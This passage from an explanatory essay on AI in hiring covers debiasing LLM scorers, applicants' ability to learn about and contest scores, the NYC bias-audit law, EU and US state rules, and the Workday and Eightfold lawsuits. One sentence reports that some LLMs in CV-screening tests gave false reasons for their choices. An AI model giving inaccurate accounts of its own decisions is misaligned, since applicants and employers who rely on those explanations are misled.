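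If the groups differ on average in something that matters for the job, perhaps because one had less access to training, closing the gap in scores would give some people the same score despite different expected performance. The employer would then pass over some stronger applicants for weaker ones. It may still decide that a more diverse workforce justifies this, but it should know it is making that choice.

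Changing the inside of an LLM is a newer approach. Karvonen and Marks tried it on four open models, in three steps.

1. They ran the model on text about people of different races and genders, and recorded the average pattern of activity inside it for each group.
2. The difference between two groups' averages gave a direction that represents race or gender within the model.
3. Whenever the model read a new CV, they moved its internal activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups.

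The method kept the gap in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points in every test, including those where instructions had failed. It also worked when applicants' universities, rather than their names, suggested their race. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. Nobody checked whether the models became worse at identifying good workers. An employer can't use the method on a commercial LLM unless the developer gives the employer access to the model's internals.

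Anzenberg and colleagues argue that employers don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness. Eightfold's model predicted which applicants reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job with an AUC of .85, compared with .77 for the best LLM, and it had the most equal pass rates between racial groups. Its higher AUC is unsurprising, because Eightfold had trained it on hiring data and the LLMs had no such training. Because the outcomes were hiring decisions, the result isn't evidence about job performance.

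Some employers may still be able to reduce a gap between groups with very little loss in the performance of their hires. They can fit the same model at several values of λ and compare validity and impact ratios on people the developers left out of the training data. For an employer that hires the top 10%, giving up .01 of validity lowers the average performance of its hires by less than 0.02 standard deviations.

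## What applicants can learn about a score and how they can contest it

An employer can check its scores for errors and bias because it has every applicant's results, but an applicant who is turned down usually has only the rejection email. To contest the decision, she would need to know that software scored her, what information it used and how it turned that information into a score.

### Why applicants can't see how software scored them

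In some cases nobody can follow the model. An LLM contains billions of numbers, and even its developers can't read a reason off them.

In others, the vendor could explain more but keeps the details secret. In May 2026 a judge ruled that Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, did not have to give its bias-testing data even to the applicants who are suing it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. The judge also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet.

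The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from the customers. Some of those customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday.

Applicants often never learn that they were scored. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's court filings from November. According to Workday, 112 of the employers that rejected or ignored the applicants in the case had switched on one of the disputed AI features, and nearly 500 had not. The applicants had no obvious way to tell which employers had used them.

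### What an explanation can show

Researchers have developed methods for explaining models that are too complicated for anyone to follow. These methods don't help when a vendor refuses to share information or an employer never mentions the score.

Supporters of algorithmic hiring say that a model can be explained more fully than a recruiter's hunch. Campion's review, for instance, argues that employers can examine how much weight each variable gets. This is clearly true of a simple weighted sum.

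| Input | Her score out of 100 | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with required skills | 70 | 50% | 35 |
| Relevant experience | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Online test | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| Total | | | 57 |

An applicant might learn that she missed the cutoff by three points and that ten more points on experience would have been enough to pass. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes what would have changed the result. For a more complicated model, software can look for similar explanations by changing the inputs and rescoring the application.

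Suppose the software gave her only 20 for experience because it missed a job in the second column of her CV. With that job included, she would have scored 50 for experience and 66 in total. She could find this mistake by checking what the software recorded about her, without understanding the model.

Explanations are much less useful when people can't interpret the inputs. HireVue's score, for example, is a weighted sum of thousands of numbers taken from the applicant's words. The company could calculate exactly what each number contributed, but learning that number 212 lowered her score by half a point would not help an applicant.

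An LLM can write a reason for its score in plain English, but some models in the CV tests described earlier gave false reasons for their choices. Editing the application and rescoring it several times to see whether the result changes is safer than relying on the model's explanation.

So the supporters' claim is right about scores with a few meaningful inputs and much weaker for other scores. Even a perfect explanation describes only how the model works. An applicant might be told, accurately, that she needed two more years of experience, even if that requirement barely predicts performance.

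Employers have a fair reason to keep some details private. If a vendor publishes the words that raise a score, applicants will use them. Showing one applicant the facts the software recorded about her is much less risky.

### What applicants say and what they do

Applicants' opinions are a poor guide to whether a tool treats them fairly. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), Lau, Stark and colleagues had 215 people do a simulated job interview with a lifelike AI avatar. The avatar was Black or White and male or female, so it shared the race or sex of some participants but not others. Everyone then received the same scripted rejection.

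People who talked to an avatar of another race perceived more ethnic bias. Those who shared only their race or only their sex with the avatar thought the process was less fair than people who shared both or neither. Everyone received the same rejection, so the decision can't explain these differences. Trust after the interview was high in every group, but the study had no human interviewer for comparison and no real job at stake.

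Lau and colleagues also cite research in which people's views of an algorithm's fairness depended partly on whether they gained or lost from it. In another study they cite, candidates considered emotion-reading software in video interviews unjust. A third study found that awareness of gender bias in algorithms can deter qualified women from applying, a loss that matters more to an employer than a low survey rating.

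Applicants' behaviour can be quite different. In the field experiments described earlier, telling people that software would score their recorded answers had little or no effect on how many finished, and most call-centre applicants who chose between an AI interviewer and a recruiter picked the AI.

Applicants who finish an AI interview may think it is unfair but need the job. The call-centre choice is better evidence of what applicants think, because they could turn down the AI and still apply. But someone can want an interview at a convenient time without wanting software to decide the outcome.

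### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use a tool covered by the law have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares the tool's results by race, sex and combinations of the two.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for audits and notices a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

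The missing audits don't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a score only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight and work experience and a recruiter's rating 30% each, but not if all three get equal weight. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how they weigh the criteria.

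Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above the four-fifths threshold. This could mean the tools were fair, but employers with worse ratios may not have published them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a bad audit could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

The law doesn't require a tool to reach any particular ratio, and employers don't generally have to offer an alternative. An applicant who dislikes what she reads can decide not to apply. But no law requires employers to publish the same figures for their recruiters, so she can't tell whether a person would treat her better. *New Research*, Consumer Reports' account of its study with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

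The city did little to make up for this. The New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to a company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and flagged one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

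The department had received only two complaints in two years. That is weak evidence that applicants were content, because people can't complain about a tool they have never heard of. Applicants who did try to complain might not have got through, since only three of the 12 test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline reached the right place.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the department has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines. This needs confirming, because the article gives no details of any fine and attributes a Colorado law to Connecticut.

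### Rights in Europe

The EU's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is more useful to an individual applicant. She can ask an employer for the personal data it holds about her, which might reveal the job missing from her CV. She also has a right not to face a significant decision made by software alone. There are exceptions, such as when she has given explicit consent, but even then she can normally give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it.

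A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for employers to avoid this rule by having a recruiter approve whatever the software recommends. In that case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning seems to apply to a vendor whose score largely determines who gets an interview, although the case did not involve hiring.

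A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a woman who was refused a contract by a mobile phone company in Austria because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles that the software had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

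Together, these rulings cover both complicated models and secretive vendors. Neither requires anyone to prove that a score is accurate, and they help only applicants who know their rights and think a single rejection is worth contesting. The right to human review does little for applicants if the reviewer just follows the score.

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must document such systems, test their accuracy and make human oversight possible. Employers must tell applicants when they use one. If the resulting decision significantly harms an applicant, they can ask what role the system played.

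The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Either way, they are too new for anyone to know how well they work. What counts as accuracy under the Act is also open to dispute. A developer might report how closely its software matches recruiters' ratings, which would be weak evidence that the software predicts job performance.

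Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers emotions in the workplace from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to software used on job applicants. Software that scores only a transcript falls outside the ban. A product that infers personality from a photograph may also fall outside it, since personality is not an emotion.

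### Rules in US states

In the US, applicants' rights depend heavily on the state.

Illinois has the most direct rule already in force. Since January 2026, employers there must tell applicants when they use AI in hiring and must not use it in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. An older Illinois law requires employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse a video interview.

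Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports that the replacement law starts on 1 January 2027 and imposes narrower duties to notify people and disclose information.

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated hiring tools and required employers to keep related records for four years. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will require larger businesses to tell applicants before software makes a hiring decision with little or no human involvement, and to explain on request how it was used. Applicants will be able to opt out unless the employer offers a human appeal or uses the software only to assess ability to do the job. For the second exception to apply, the software must also work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate.

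That last condition is unusual because it makes an applicant's rights depend partly on whether the tool works. Its effect will depend on what evidence the regulator accepts. The "No Robo Bosses Act", which California's legislature passed in August 2026, deals with firing and discipline, so it would not help applicants.

The federal government has moved the other way. According to Mills, the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memo that federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with the civil rights law they are meant to enforce. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In September, 14 state attorneys general replied that the doctrine remains valid.

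This dispute also affects the quality of hiring decisions. Adverse impact triggers the federal duty to validate a selection method, so weaker enforcement removes one of the few legal reasons to find out whether a score predicts performance.

### Whether a vendor can be liable

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether applicants can sue the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, brought the case in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, drawing on Reuters). Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

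A long run of rejections proves little by itself. UK graduate vacancies attract an average of 140 applicants each. If all the applicants for each job were equally strong, any one of them would have about a 50% chance of being rejected for 100 jobs in a row. A quick rejection suggests automation, but it could come from a fixed rule about location or the right to work rather than an AI score.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed. The applicants argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent by screening people for them.

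On 22 June 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs add claims under California's civil rights law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so Workday's liability does not depend on its customers' liability. The law could also protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

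Lin also allowed one applicant to argue that the software inferred illness from signs such as medical leave. She struck out a late attempt to hold Workday liable for how it hires its own staff. She ruled that the surviving claims could succeed if the applicants prove their allegations, but she did not find that the software discriminated against anyone.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim as a group. She described their shared injury as being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined the claim.

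In September 2026 the applicants asked to bring their claims as a class action. In November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. Workday adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

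Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that used the disputed features and employers that did not. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that software scored the applicant. But the similar outcomes don't show that the features made no difference, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit.

A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced, both at employers with the features switched on and at employers with them switched off. That requires the customers' applicant data, which Workday does not have to produce. An applicant who was never told about a score can therefore be dropped from the case for failing to show that she received one.

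### Whether a score is a consumer report

Applicants suing the vendor Eightfold have brought a claim that does not require them to prove bias. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that the company secretly collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. They argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law best known for covering credit checks.

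If a court agreed, an employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain a score. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer would have to give her a copy and a chance to dispute mistakes. One of the two plaintiffs, Erin Kistler, told the New York Times that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues". The National Law Review, which quotes her, notes that damages for each wilful violation run from $100 to $1,000, so the total could be very large for a company with profiles of a billion people.

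The complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers data from online sources, including social media (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). Eightfold disputes this and says it uses only what candidates choose to share and what its customers supply. In a July brief asking the court to dismiss the case, it argued that it is a software company and does not sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

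A win for the applicants would do much to ensure that people are told about their scores, but less to fix bad scoring. An applicant with a job missing from her CV could have it added, but someone whose record is correct could not easily dispute how much weight the software gives it.

### What outsiders could check

Nearly all of these rules concern discrimination, notice or personal data, and none requires an employer to publish how well high scorers do the job. Disclosure could help outsiders judge the quality of hiring decisions, but it would have to include quite different information.

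| What the vendor or employer discloses | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| The training label or scoring rubric | Whether the software learned from job results or copied recruiters' opinions |
| The correlation between scores and later performance, with the sample and outcome | Whether high scorers do better work |
| The performance of some low scorers who were hired anyway | Whether the employer is rejecting good applicants |
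| Pass rates at the cut-off in use, by group and type of job | Whether the tool has adverse impact in practice |
| The date of each change to the model or prompt | Whether the evidence applies to the current version |

This list omits the source code because someone who had read all of it would still need performance records to find out whether the scores predict anything. An independent researcher could analyse those records privately and publish only the results, so no individual's data would have to be made public.

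Most employers could not produce good evidence alone that a score predicts job performance. If a score has a validity of .20, a study needs about 190 people to have a good chance of distinguishing it from a useless one. If the employer hired only the top 10% on that score, range restriction cuts the correlation among its staff to about .08, and the study needs around 1,100 hires. A vendor with hundreds of clients could pool their results, but it would need access to their performance records.

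Before seeing any results, the vendor should also commit to publishing all of them. If 40 clients each tested a useless score, about one would find a statistically significant positive correlation by chance, and a salesperson would want to show that study.
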